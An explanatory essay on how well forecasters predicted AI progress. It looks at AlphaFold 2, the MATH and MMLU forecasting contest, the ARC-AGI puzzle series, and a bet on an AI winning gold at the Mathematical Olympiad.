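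The other main change was that AlphaFold 2 produced three-dimensional coordinates directly. The first AlphaFold predicted distances, and a separate procedure then found a shape that fitted them. DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 end to end, adjusting every earlier stage to reduce errors in the final coordinates. The network also accurately estimated its own error for each residue.

AlphaFold 2 easily passes the working test for a method-driven jump, because other teams' results show roughly how far earlier methods could go. Those teams had two years to build on the first AlphaFold and the ideas around it. They overtook it, but reached only the low 60s on the hardest proteins, while AlphaFold 2 reached the high 80s. Contact prediction, which had driven the previous two gains, did not improve in 2020. More data does not explain the jump either, since AlQuraishi had pointed out in 2018 that new structures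 were not appearing at an increasing rate. DeepMind used 128 Google-designed processor cores for a few weeks. It described this as relatively modest by the standards of large AI models, though it was a lot for a university laboratory.

End-to-end prediction, which turned out to matter, was public by 2018 because AlQuraishi's own program used it. But that program had done badly in the contest, partly because it made little use of related sequences, so the evidence available at the time counted against the approach.

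### Surprise remembered afterwards

The reactions usually quoted date from after the announcement. John Moult, who co-founded CASP, spoke of "wondering if we'd ever get there". Venki Ramakrishnan, a Nobel laureate in structural biology, said the advance had come "decades before many people in the field would have predicted". The assessor Andrei Lupas said AlphaFold's models had solved a structure his group had been stuck on for nearly a decade.

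Like the recollections about Go, these remarks are weaker evidence than a dated forecast. All three also appeared in DeepMind's own announcement, and DeepMind had no reason to quote anyone who was unimpressed. The remarks also don't fit the written record well. The 2019 overview, which Moult co-wrote, called the fold problem essentially solved and expected more progress the next year, so his remark is probably about the decades before that. None of the dated forecasts described above put a solution decades away. AlQuraishi did write in 2018 that "we could just as well be 20 years out", but he meant prediction from a single sequence without related sequences, which is a harder problem.

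AlQuraishi is the only person whose recollection can be compared with what he wrote earlier. In 2020 he recalled that he had privately expected scores above 90 for most proteins only in the late 2020s. He had never published that expectation, but it agrees with his 2018 remarks about fine detail, and it is reasonable to believe him. When people on Twitter credited him with predicting the result, he objected that he "most certainly had not". His published forecast for the fold was about two years too late, and his unpublished forecast for the details was too late by most of a decade.

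People's actions at the time are better evidence of what they expected than their later recollections. The organizers were worried enough about cheating that Lupas set DeepMind an extra test, a membrane protein. AlQuraishi had heard before the conference that DeepMind would declare the problem solved, and he guessed that this meant a median score of about 80. Even with that hint, his guess was 12 points too low.

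### Was folding solved?

CASP's *Artificial intelligence solution to a 50-year-old science challenge could ‘revolutionise’ medical research* (2020) quoted one organizer as saying that the problem had been "largely solved for single proteins". Some scientists objected that a real solution to protein folding would also have to work without related sequences, which a protein doesn't use when it folds, and explain how the loose chain folds into its final shape.

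The organizers replied to both objections in their overview of the 2020 round, *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2021). On the first, they reported that accuracy on the hardest proteins no longer fell when alignments contained fewer sequences. DeepMind's larger tests did find a drop below about 30 sequences, although some models were very accurate with only one. The second objection goes back to an argument from the late 1960s that a protein has too many possible shapes to find the right one by searching, so its sequence must also encode a particular route. The organizers called this a fallacy because energy falls steadily as the chain folds, which is enough to guide it, and biologists have designed many proteins that fold properly without designing a route for them.

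That reply shows that a program can predict a protein's final shape without modelling how the protein folds, but it doesn't explain the folding. The organizers acknowledged the unease about not knowing what the network has learned about the physics. AlQuraishi did call the result a solution for single proteins, but he regarded the folding process as a separate problem that might take 5, 10 or 100 years to solve. He had made the same distinction in 2018, when he wrote that the process "remains very far from being solved", so his four-year forecast covered only the final structure.

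## What did the 2021 forecasting contest predict for MATH and MMLU?

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt's research group opened a forecasting contest on Hypermind that covered four benchmarks. For each one, forecasters gave a full probability distribution for the best score that any system would have reached by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. AlQuraishi's protein structure forecast had given a target score and a date, but no probabilities. Each benchmark had a $5,000 prize pool, with more of the money set aside for the later dates. Entries closed at the end of September.

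Two of the benchmarks, MATH and MMLU, test language models. The third, Something Something v2, tests whether a system can recognize what is happening in a video. The fourth tests robustness by measuring how often a system correctly classifies small CIFAR-10 photographs that an adversary has slightly altered to fool it.

Under the rules for the language questions in Steinhardt's *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023*, a score counted if a paper or a company's official channel reported it by the deadline, even if nobody outside the company could use the model. On MATH, a model could write out its working before answering, and developers could train it on anything except the test questions. On MMLU, they could not train it specifically on the benchmark's data.

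### What the two tests contain

*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced MATH, a set of 12,500 problems from American school competitions. In one problem, Tom has a red marble, a green one, a blue one and three identical yellow ones, and the solver must count the different groups of two he can choose. The answer is 7, because he can choose two yellows or any of six pairs of different colours. A model gets credit only if its final answer matches the correct one, and guessing hardly helps because the problems aren't multiple choice. Six university students each tried 20 of the problems in an hour without a calculator. A student who disliked mathematics solved 8, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad solved 18.

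MMLU is a much broader test, with 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020, *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*). Many of the questions came from practice exams that students had found online. One medical question describes a man with a low calcium level after thyroid surgery and asks which of four blood vessels the surgeons damaged. An easier one asks how many numbers are in the list from 25 to 100, and the choices are 75, 76, 22 and 23. Guessing scores 25%. Online workers without special training scored 34.5%, and the paper estimates, partly by educated guess, that experts would score about 89.8%.

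### What forecasters had to go on

The best score on MATH in mid-2021 was 6.9%, from a version of OpenAI's GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters and extra training on mathematics exercises. GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger but lacked the extra training, scored 5.2%.

In the MATH paper, Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters to score 40% if the trend continued. GPT-3 had 1.75 × 10¹¹ parameters. The estimate can be reproduced from their published scores. The smallest GPT-2 scored 5.4%, and a version 15 times larger, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 6.9%, so a 15-fold increase in size added 1.5 points. Getting from 6.9% to 40% takes another 33.1 points, or about 22 such increases, and multiplying 1.5 billion by 15 twenty-two times gives roughly 10³⁵.

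The exact number was very unreliable because it was extrapolated from a few small models that all scored close to zero. The scores of Google's much larger PaLM models, published in 2022, rise more steeply with size. Repeating the calculation with them gives a little over 10¹⁹ parameters, still tens of millions of times the size of the largest PaLM. Both trends therefore support the paper's conclusion that larger models of the same kind would not solve MATH and that progress would probably need new algorithms.

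The extrapolation did not estimate when somebody would find those algorithms. A forecaster could read it as a reason to expect low scores for years, or as a sign that the score depended almost entirely on whether somebody found a new method before the deadline. The second reading calls for a very wide distribution, with most of the probability near 7% and a long tail above it.

The Hypermind crowd's central forecasts for MATH were 12.7% in 2022, 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025. These were bold forecasts, since making models bigger had barely raised scores on the test, and some well-informed people thought they were too high. Steinhardt, a co-author of the MATH paper, wrote that the predicted trend "still just seems wild to me". He doubted that his own range for 2025 would have included 50%, but he assumed the crowd was right and published no numbers of his own. Eli Lifland, who ranked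 near the top of Metaculus's leaderboard, forecast slower progress than the crowd on MATH and MMLU, and thought Steinhardt was deferring to the crowd too much. At least one person had told Steinhardt's group that MATH was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do.

### The results for June 2022

| Benchmark | Forecast | Result | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 |
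| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 |
| Something Something v2 (video) | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 |
| CIFAR-10 under attack (robustness) | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 |

The results for MATH and MMLU fell above the crowd's 90% credible intervals. The other two fell inside theirs, though some way from the middle. If the intervals had been well calibrated and the four questions independent, two or more results would have fallen outside them about 5% of the time. But MATH and MMLU both test language models, so their misses are weaker evidence of overconfidence than two independent misses would be. The size of the MATH miss is stronger evidence. Ajeya Cotra wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence in 2023 that the crowd had thought any score above 20% extremely unlikely.

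Robustness was the only area where progress was slower than the crowd forecast. Steinhardt found this somewhat worrying because it suggested that AI systems' capabilities were improving faster than their safety. A result four points below the forecast on one benchmark can't establish that.

Google published Minerva's MATH score on 30 June 2022, the day the question closed. Steinhardt heard that the timing was a coincidence. If Google had published a day later, the best published score at closing would still have been 6.9%, and the crowd's forecast would have looked slightly too optimistic. Its forecast for the following year, only 21%, would still have been too low.

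### How Minerva reached 50%

Minerva's score of 50.3% came from three techniques on top of PaLM, and the published results show how much two of them added.

The first was further training on mathematical text. Programs that collect web pages for training usually strip out formulas along with the page's code. Lewkowycz and colleagues wrote a cleaning process that kept the formulas, and they added scientific papers in their original notation. Their largest model trained on 26 billion tokens of this material, less than one pass through the collection. It scored 33.6%, up from PaLM's 8.8%.

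The second technique was written reasoning. Each prompt contained four solved problems followed by a new one, which the model answered in the same style, writing out the steps before giving a final answer. Writing the steps lets the model keep track of intermediate results, much as a person does on scrap paper. PaLM scored 8.8%, apparently with the same kind of prompt, so the written steps weren't enough without the mathematical training, but the comparison doesn't show how much they contributed.

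The third was majority voting over 64 solutions to each problem, which raised the score from 33.6% to 50.3%. Suppose that on the marble problem 20 of the 64 attempts give the correct answer, 7, and the other 44 are spread over a dozen wrong answers with no more than ten votes each. Voting still selects 7, even though the model is wrong more than two thirds of the time. The method works because correct solutions usually reach the same answer while wrong ones scatter over many, so it fails when the model keeps making the same mistake.

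Even without voting, the score of 33.6% was higher than the crowd's forecast for 2024. So the crowd underestimated progress whether or not 64 attempts per problem is a fair way to take a test.

Lewkowycz and colleagues also checked whether the model had memorized the answers. They took 100 problems that a mid-sized Minerva had solved with the largest majorities among its sampled answers, searched the training pages for them and found none. When they changed the wording or the numbers in 20 solved problems, accuracy did not clearly drop. They also read a sample of solutions and estimated that about 8% of the correct answers came from faulty reasoning. These checks are small, but together they make it likely that most of the jump was real.

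The MATH paper gave forecasters in September 2021 one good clue that this was coming. Extra training on mathematics exercises had helped a model with 0.1 billion parameters slightly outscore one 130 times its size. The paper also contained a misleading clue. When Hendrycks and colleagues had GPT-2 write out its steps before answering, its score fell from 6.9% to 5.3%, probably because an early mistake made the later steps wrong too. They suggested that written steps might help once models became more reliable, which is roughly what happened. The papers that Lewkowycz and colleagues cite for chain-of-thought prompting (having the model write out its steps) and for majority voting both date from 2022, after the contest had closed to new entries, so forecasters could have guessed that such techniques would appear but could not have read about their results.

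### Why MMLU rose

The MMLU forecast failed sooner and for a more ordinary reason. In December 2021, a little over two months after entries closed, DeepMind reported in *Scaling Language Models* (2021) that its model Gopher had scored 60.0%, which was above the forecast for June 2022. DeepMind's next model, Chinchilla, scored 67.6% in March 2022, according to *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). (The leaderboard that Steinhardt used has 67.5%.) That was above the crowd's forecast of 63.4% for June 2023, fifteen months later.

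Gopher was a standard language model with 280 billion parameters, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion. Size alone probably doesn't explain its 16-point gain over GPT-3's score of 43.9%. Steinhardt's group thought better training and perhaps better data had contributed. DeepMind then compared over 400 training runs and concluded that developers were making their models too large and training them on too little text. It therefore gave Chinchilla a quarter of Gopher's parameters and four times the data, using the same computing budget, and the score rose by 7.6 points.

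By the working test used for Go and proteins, Chinchilla's part of the gain probably wasn't method-driven, though one could call it that because its recipe was a real discovery. Google's PaLM, which came out in April 2022, had 540 billion parameters and was trained on too little text by Chinchilla's standard. It scored 58.7% on the science and mathematics subjects in MMLU, while Chinchilla scored 54.9%. So at least on that third of the test, a bigger model built the old way did as well by the same date.

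Model size affected performance on the two benchmarks very differently. Gopher beat smaller models on 55 of the 57 MMLU subjects. The exceptions were abstract algebra and high-school mathematics, where greater size seemed to hurt. Chinchilla did worse than Gopher on college mathematics. As late as March 2022, the leading language models were improving quickly on tests of knowledge but showed little sign of the coming breakthrough on MATH.

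The forecasters therefore missed both the jump on MATH, which needed a new method, and the gain on MMLU, which mostly did not. For MMLU, they seem to have underestimated how much effort and money companies would put into language models after GPT-3.

### Was the contest to blame?

Hypermind's cap on the width of a forecaster's distribution was a problem, and it varied between questions for no obvious reason. In his notes on MMLU at the time, Lifland complained, "Why is the max SD so low???" (SD is the standard deviation, a measure of spread.) He later estimated about a 40% chance that a wider distribution would have brought the MMLU result inside his 90% interval.

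The cap doesn't explain the miss on MATH. Lifland had not reached it on that question. He would have given higher scores more weight if the form had let him combine several distributions, but he was about 90% sure that the actual score, 50.3%, would still have been above his 95th percentile. If the top of the crowd's range was about 20%, tripling its distance from the median would have raised it only to about 35%, still below the actual score.

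The incentives were weak too. Only $3,000 of the contest's $30,000 was for the 2022 results, and that money also covered two questions on computing power. That is about $500 a question, or some $7 for each participant. A participant who commented on *AI forecasting two years in* suspected that the form also anchored less informed entrants by displaying the current score.

Steinhardt had also bought a forecast that avoided most of these problems. He paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record and a particular interest in AI, to predict the best MATH score in 2026 using any distribution they liked. Minerva's 50.3% was at about the 75th percentile of their forecast, so they had given roughly a one-in-four chance of a higher score within five years. Minerva reached 50.3% after one year. Their forecast for 2026 was not unreasonable in itself, since a quarter of results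 should land above the 75th percentile. But a record score can't fall, so their probability of reaching 50.3% by 2022 could not have been more than 25%, and was presumably far lower.

This is the best evidence that the contest's design wasn't the main cause. But Lifland belonged to Samotsvety and may have shared his views with the group, so the evidence isn't entirely independent.

A lack of skill is harder to rule out. Cotra calls the contest's entrants superforecasters, but the questions appear to have been open to anyone. Steinhardt's reply is that the crowd did better than he did, and probably better than most machine-learning researchers would have done. The first half is convincing, since he had explicitly thought the crowd's numbers for MATH were high. The second half rests on his impression that he expected faster progress than most of his colleagues, and none of them had registered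 a forecast that could confirm it. (The following year's results, when some of them had, were kinder to the experts.)

Lifland came 70th of 146 in the contest's 2022 rankings, slightly better than average despite what he calls two bad misses. In *Personal forecasting retrospective 2020 2022* he blames his own reasoning more than the form. He says he underestimated how many easy improvements were available to the researchers who took up language models after GPT-3. He says he also paid too little attention to how quickly models had improved on other new language tests, such as SuperGLUE, where they passed the human score in about a year and a half. The AI researcher Owain Evans made a similar point with LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word, on which the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the first paper.

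Both examples are fair, but both men chose them after seeing the result, as Evans acknowledged. Forecasters in 2021 also had a specific reason to treat MATH as an exception, because the paper that introduced it had shown that the larger models which were solving other language tests did barely better on this one. The history of other tests justified a longer upper tail, but it less clearly justified a much higher median, given that the published record was still 6.9% the day before the deadline.

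### The targets for 2023, 2024 and 2025

By June 2023 the best MATH score was 69.6%, more than three times the crowd's forecast of 21%. It came from a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained further on mathematics. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt guesses that about 11 points of the year's gain came from a larger and better-trained model, and about 8 from training it on correct step-by-step solutions. If so, scale had begun to help on MATH as well after Minerva's jump. On MMLU, GPT-4 scored 86.4%, 23 points above the crowd's forecast and close to the estimated level of human experts.

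These scores meant that the crowd's remaining MATH forecasts, 31% for 2024 and 52% for 2025, were certain to be too low. Each question asked for the highest score reached by its date, which can't go down, so both results had to be at least 69.6%. On MMLU, the crowd had expected a gain of about six points between 2022 and 2023. At that pace, the score would have been around 76% in 2025, ten points below what GPT-4 had already achieved.

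The final score on MATH is less certain than the direction of the forecasters' error. By 2025 the best models scored above 97% on a sample of 500 of the test problems, but the contest had asked about the whole test. A follow-up question on the later dates, Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* (2022), closed on 29 June 2025, with the official answer due two months later. Forecasters there adjusted quickly to Minerva, and in July 2022, a few weeks after its release, their median forecast for June 2024 was 83%.

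## What was expected of the ARC puzzles before o3 and after?

The ARC puzzles require hardly any of the knowledge that people take years to acquire for MATH, yet language models kept failing them for longer. François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, published the puzzles in 2019 as the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1 because two successors have followed.

Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then applies it to a new grid. Programs usually receive the ten possible colours as digits. Here is a small made-up example, with 0 for an empty cell:

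| | Pair 1, input | Pair 1, output | Pair 2, input | Pair 2, output | Test input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | 0 3 0 | 0 3 0 | 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 | 0 0 4 |
| Middle row | 0 0 0 | 0 3 0 | 5 0 0 | 5 0 0 | 7 0 0 |
| Bottom row | 0 0 0 | 0 3 0 | 0 0 0 | 5 0 0 | 0 0 0 |

Each colour must spread only downwards from its cell. The first pair would also fit a rule in which a coloured cell fills its whole column, but in the second pair the cell above the 5 stays empty. The rows of the answer are therefore 0 0 4, 7 0 4 and 7 0 4. Real puzzles usually have bigger grids and less obvious rules.

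In June 2024 Chollet told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*, that he wanted a kind of IQ test for machines that memorization couldn't beat. The puzzles require only basic ideas that young children have, such as objects, counting and symmetry. But each puzzle has its own rule, so remembering old solutions doesn't help much.

The interview marked the launch of the ARC Prize, a yearly contest set up by Chollet and Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the software company Zapier. They offered $500,000 to the first team to score 85% on 100 private puzzles. Entries had to run on one modest graphics chip within about 12 hours, or roughly seven minutes a puzzle, and winners had to publish their solutions. Entries also had to run offline, which excluded GPT-4o and other models available only over the internet, though a separate leaderboard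 accepted them.

The 85% target was roughly the average score of online workers on the easier training puzzles. Two people who tried the private puzzles scored 97% and 98%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

### Two very different trends

General language models such as GPT-4o had reached only 5% by 2024, but specialised entries did much better. Jack Cole's, which led when the prize launched, scored about 35% with a model of only 240 million parameters. Cole had trained the model on millions of generated puzzles. For each test puzzle, the program trained a fresh copy of the model on that puzzle's examples before answering. Chollet told Patel that without this extra training, such a model scored 1% or 2%.

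The contest pushed scores up quickly. The leading entry passed 40% in July 2024, and ARC Prize reported that by December a large ensemble of contest entries could score 81% on the private puzzles. No one could have entered that ensemble as a single program, but its score suggests that ARC-AGI-1 was close to being solved even without o3, though someone who followed only GPT models would not have known this.

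### What people expected in 2024

Patel asked Chollet whether the biggest language model in a year might score 80% on the ARC puzzles. Chollet was "pretty skeptical" but didn't rule it out. He thought that language models store an enormous number of small procedures and fetch the one that fits, but can't assemble a new one for an unfamiliar puzzle because they stop learning once training ends.

Patel replied that many people who believed in scaling partly agreed. They thought bigger models would also need some way of adapting to each problem, perhaps through reinforcement learning, but that developers could add it fairly easily. Chollet answered that this was "everything", not a technical detail. The two camps largely agreed on what was missing but disagreed about how hard it would be to add.

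Knoop did not expect anyone to reach 85% that year. He quoted a former colleague's rule of thumb, "the longer it takes, the longer it takes," and thought ARC would take years to solve.

A few days later Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, published a result that seemed to contradict them. In *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* (Greenblatt, 2024), he had GPT-4o write about 8,000 short programs for each puzzle. He ran them on the example pairs, kept those that gave the right outputs, and chose the answer by a vote among their outputs. When the most promising programs failed, he showed GPT-4o their outputs and asked it to fix the programs, which raised the score from 37% to 50%.

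The title's claim to a record didn't hold up. Greenblatt had used public puzzles, which turned out to be easier than the private ones. Cole's entry had also scored a little over 50% on the public puzzles. Greenblatt said he would not have claimed the record had he known. His method still raised GPT-4o's score to ten times its usual level, using over a thousand times as much computing power per puzzle as earlier entries.

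Greenblatt also estimated what three top engineers could do with a year, $10 million of computing power and the ability to train GPT-4o further. He gave them a 70% chance of beating typical online workers on the test puzzles for under $100 a puzzle, and a 35% chance of reaching 85%. He guessed that typical workers would score about 70%. He also gave an 80% chance that the next generation of models would substantially raise the score, and expected ARC to be a benchmark that "just gets solved by scale".

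Another clue came in September, when OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, and ARC Prize found that it beat GPT-4o on the public puzzles. The organisers predicted that they would see many more charts plotting accuracy against the computing power a model uses while answering.

Traders on Manifold's *Will the ARC-AGI grand prize be claimed by end of 2025?* were more optimistic than Knoop. On 16 December 2024 they gave a 49% chance of a score of 85%, the level needed to win the prize. One trader had bought at 54% after reading about a new result from training on each puzzle's examples. Another, asked to explain a higher estimate, called it "vibes based for the most part".

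### The o3 result

Four days later ARC Prize announced that OpenAI's o3 had scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power. At the prices OpenAI later charged for its o3-pro model, the lower-scoring run would have cost about $27 a puzzle and the higher-scoring one $4,560. The organisers had paid people about $5 a puzzle.

Most of o3's advantage was already there at the lower-compute setting, and the extra computing power added relatively little. The 172-fold increase was about 7.4 doublings, so each doubling added 1.6 points. Greenblatt's method had gained about 3 points per doubling, though from a much lower score, and he calculated that it would need some two million programs per puzzle to reach 70%.

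"All intuition about AI capabilities will need to get updated for o3," Chollet wrote in a statement Willison (2024) reproduced the same day. But people's intuitions had differed, and o3 contradicted some more than others.

Chollet had doubted that a language model would reach 80% within a year, but o3 passed that score in six months if the expensive run counts. This refutes him only if o3 is a language model in the sense he meant. The ARC Prize announcement argues that it is something new. It suggests that o3 searches through many possible chains of reasoning and uses another model to judge them, which would be a way of building a procedure for each puzzle. The organisers acknowledged that this was speculation.

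If they were right, Chollet had correctly identified what was missing but misjudged how soon someone would supply it. But o3 only partly confirmed his view. In June, a commenter on Greenblatt's post had suggested that a language model that took the puzzles as prompts and returned good answers would disprove the claim that neural networks would need explicit programs to solve ARC. o3 did roughly that, although it made 6 or 1,024 attempts at each puzzle.

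Greenblatt's forecasts look better. Nobody ran the project he imagined, but he had thought it likely that AI could beat his estimate of typical workers' scores for under $100 a puzzle, and o3 did so for well under that. He had thought it less likely than not that anyone could reach 85% for under $100, and o3 reached it only at a far higher cost. His remark about scale was less accurate, since the organisers were probably right that a bigger GPT-4 would not have achieved these scores.

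The Manifold traders had less reason to be surprised by o3 than their 49% forecast suggests. That forecast was for an entry that met the contest's rules, which o3 did not. A winning entry would have had to score at least 85%, so to be consistent the traders had to give at least a 49% chance that some system, eligible or not, would reach that score by the end of 2025. o3 reached it a year before that deadline. The traders were, if anything, too optimistic about the prize itself, because nobody won it in 2025.

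The people most surprised were those who had extrapolated from GPT-3 and GPT-4o. They had not foreseen the kind of system o3 would be. It is also somewhat unclear what the score measured, because OpenAI had trained this o3 on three quarters of the public training puzzles and ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model from the one tested.

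### ARC-AGI-2

In the o3 announcement, Chollet also forecast from early data that o3 might score under 30% on the next version of the test, even with a lot of computing power, while a smart person would score over 95%. ARC Prize launched that version, ARC-AGI-2, on 24 March 2025 with the same kind of puzzle, and existing AI systems scored below 10%. At least two members of the public had solved each puzzle, so the low scores weren't due to impossible questions.

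Some forecasters expected the new test to be beaten quickly too. Manifold's *ARC-AGI-2 prize winning score >=50% in 2025?* covered the contest, which limited computing power. Soon after launch, traders were offering to bet against a score of 50% at even odds or slightly worse. One trader, who wrote "i got owned", later recalled that a related market had risen above 50% before OpenAI released GPT-5, which did worse than expected.

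Those who bet against it were right. The winning entry scored 24%, as ARC Prize (2025) reported that December. Commercial systems did better. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 37.6% at $2.20 a puzzle, and a system from Poetiq scored 54% at about $31 a puzzle. Poetiq's system ran Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 31% by itself, in a loop that repeatedly checked and revised the model's answers. Greenblatt had used one round of checking and revision the year before.

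In the same report, the organisers judged that reaching 85% on ARC-AGI-2 was now mainly an engineering problem, but doing it cheaply still needed new science. A year later people had done both. On 4 December 2026 ARC Prize announced that four teams had passed 85% on the private puzzles. Yi-Chia Chen came first with 91.25%, according to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) describes the win as the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize. Knoop had said two and a half years earlier that ARC would take years, and he was right about his own contest, which was won on a harder set of puzzles.

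The organisers seem to have overestimated how much new science the cheaper solution would need. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) attributes another leading entry's 87% on the public leaderboard to many complementary choices rather than a single breakthrough. The team took an openly available language model with 176 billion parameters and compressed it to fit on four small graphics chips. Several copies then wrote and tested programs for each puzzle, and a further step revised their answers. This looks more like good engineering than a scientific advance. However, Faisal reports that a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, reached almost 36% on the public leaderboard, which probably did take new ideas.

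The models may also have become familiar with the format. While checking Gemini 3 in late 2025, ARC Prize noticed that the model used the puzzles' standard colour code in its reasoning, although the prompt had not mentioned ARC or colours. ARC Prize concluded that ARC data was well represented in the model's training and was raising scores by an amount it couldn't measure. A forecaster who expected the puzzles to stay equally novel to models would therefore have underestimated the pace of progress.

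### ARC-AGI-3

The third version, released on 25 March 2026, replaced the grid puzzles with simple turn-based games. Players get no instructions and must work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The score depends on how many moves a player needs compared with people. In December 2025 the organisers had written that they thought the new format "will require new ideas", but they gave no date or probability. The launch text, reposted on Elektrine, described the games as measuring the gap between following instructions and exploring an unfamiliar situation.

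The first results supported them. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. The blogger ddxgz had expected low scores but was surprised by how low they were. After the contest's first deadline on 30 June, ARC Prize (2026) still described the games as hard for AI. In July GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8%, which The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called "scandalous" for a model that was refuting mathematical conjectures.

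The table gives scores for GPT-6 Astra, which came next, and for later models. Each was tested with two versions of the harness, the software that connects a model to the games. The standard version carries forward only the notes a model saves, while the other preserves the model's earlier reasoning between moves.

| Reported in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
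| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Astra needed fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels. Scores on the test had risen from under 1% to almost 100% in about four months, although the rise is smaller when the harness is kept the same.

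Warnings appeared in the final weeks. On 29 July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) showed that GPT-5.6 Sol did far better when it could keep its reasoning and summarize long sessions. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists an entry with the same date that scored 100% on the public demonstration games. Developers can practise on those games, so this result was weaker evidence about the private ones. But by August, anyone still forecasting from the official score of 7.8% was using a number that understated what the model could do.

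It is unclear whether this jump was method-driven. Preserving the model's reasoning is a change of method, but tripling 7.8% gives only about 23%, and Astra scored 62.7% without preserved reasoning. The rest of the gain came with the new model, and outsiders can't tell how much of it was due to better training and how much to scale.

The prediction that new ideas would be needed is just as hard to judge. Tufa Labs, which led the contest in June, said its gains came from better underlying models and the ability to see images of the games, and that hand-built tools had made its system worse. Frieder's team did not train its model on the test games. Its agents tried short sequences of moves to test guesses about the rules, and saved what they learned in files. This is at most a modest new idea. Under the contest's offline conditions, however, the best entry reached only 72.56%, and the $700,000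 grand prize for ARC-AGI-3 remains unclaimed.

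## How did bets on an AI gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad turn out?

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest for school students from more than 100 countries. On each of two days, students have four and a half hours to solve three problems and write a full proof for each problem. Graders award up to 7 points a problem, so a perfect score is 42. A right answer without a proof earns at most 1 point, whereas on the MATH benchmark a model gets full credit for the right final answer.

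About the top 8% of students win gold, so the score needed depends on how well everyone does that year. Shortly before the 2025 contest, Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* (2025) reported that gold had taken four complete solutions in three of the past ten years and five in the other seven. Each of the contest's two days usually has an easy, a medium and a hard problem, in that order, so problems 3 and 6 are usually the hard ones.

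### The bet

In November 2021 two AI safety researchers, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, argued about the speed of AI progress. Christiano expected mostly smooth progress, with large changes foreseeable from trends, while Yudkowsky expected leaps that people could not foresee that way. They looked for events in the next few years whose likelihood they disagreed about, and an AI gold medal was one of the few they found.

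Christiano changed his estimates a lot during the exchange. He first gave around a 1% chance of gold by 2024, then less than 4% by the end of 2025. He then considered how a very good theorem-proving program would have done in ten past contests, and thought gold looked winnable in two, tough but possible in four, and unlikely in four. He also found that he had underestimated how often solving four problems was enough for gold. He ended at 8% for gold in any contest from 2022 to 2025, and 4% for an AI solving the hardest problem in one of them.

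Yudkowsky put much less work into his figure. Someone in the discussion mentioned that Metaculus gave about 8% for gold by 2025, and Yudkowsky doubled it to "at least 16%", adding that he would have to look into the subject before saying how much higher he would go. He suspected that theorem proving was missing an idea, as Go had been before neural networks could guide the search, so he thought it quite possible that a new method would bring a jump, though unlikely by 2025.

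In February 2022, Christiano recorded both positions in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would get "1 bit of epistemic credit" and no money. Christiano also warned that the bet was a poor test of their larger disagreement, because theorem proving had almost no trend to extrapolate and few people had invested in it. His case for smooth progress concerned crowded, economically important fields, so a sudden jump in a neglected one would be only weak evidence against it.

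### How the forecasts moved

Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021) opened in March 2021. After the 2025 result, someone posted on X a list of median forecasts that appears to come from this question. The table also includes the median that a participant mentioned in the November 2021 exchange.

| Date of forecast | Median year for gold | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| July 2021 | 2043 | 22 |
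| November 2021 | 2039 | 18 |
| July 2022 | 2029 | 7 |
| July 2023 | 2028 | 5 |
| July 2024 | 2026 | 2 |

The forecast moved most, by ten years, between November 2021 and July 2022. During those months OpenAI built a program that proved two Olympiad problems, and Minerva made its jump on MATH. The list has no forecast from between the two events, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

Even after that correction, the forecasts were still too late. In July 2022 the median forecast put gold seven years away, and it came in three. A year later the median was five years, and gold came in two. These are repeated forecasts of the same event, so they count as one large error that shrank over time. The open-source condition also made the forecast dates later, because forecasters had to allow for companies keeping a winning system private.

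Traders in a Manifold market on the bet were far more optimistic than either bettor. Before April 2022, one trader had pushed the price down from 58% to 40%. The trader thought the trade was a bargain but complained that the money would be tied up for years.

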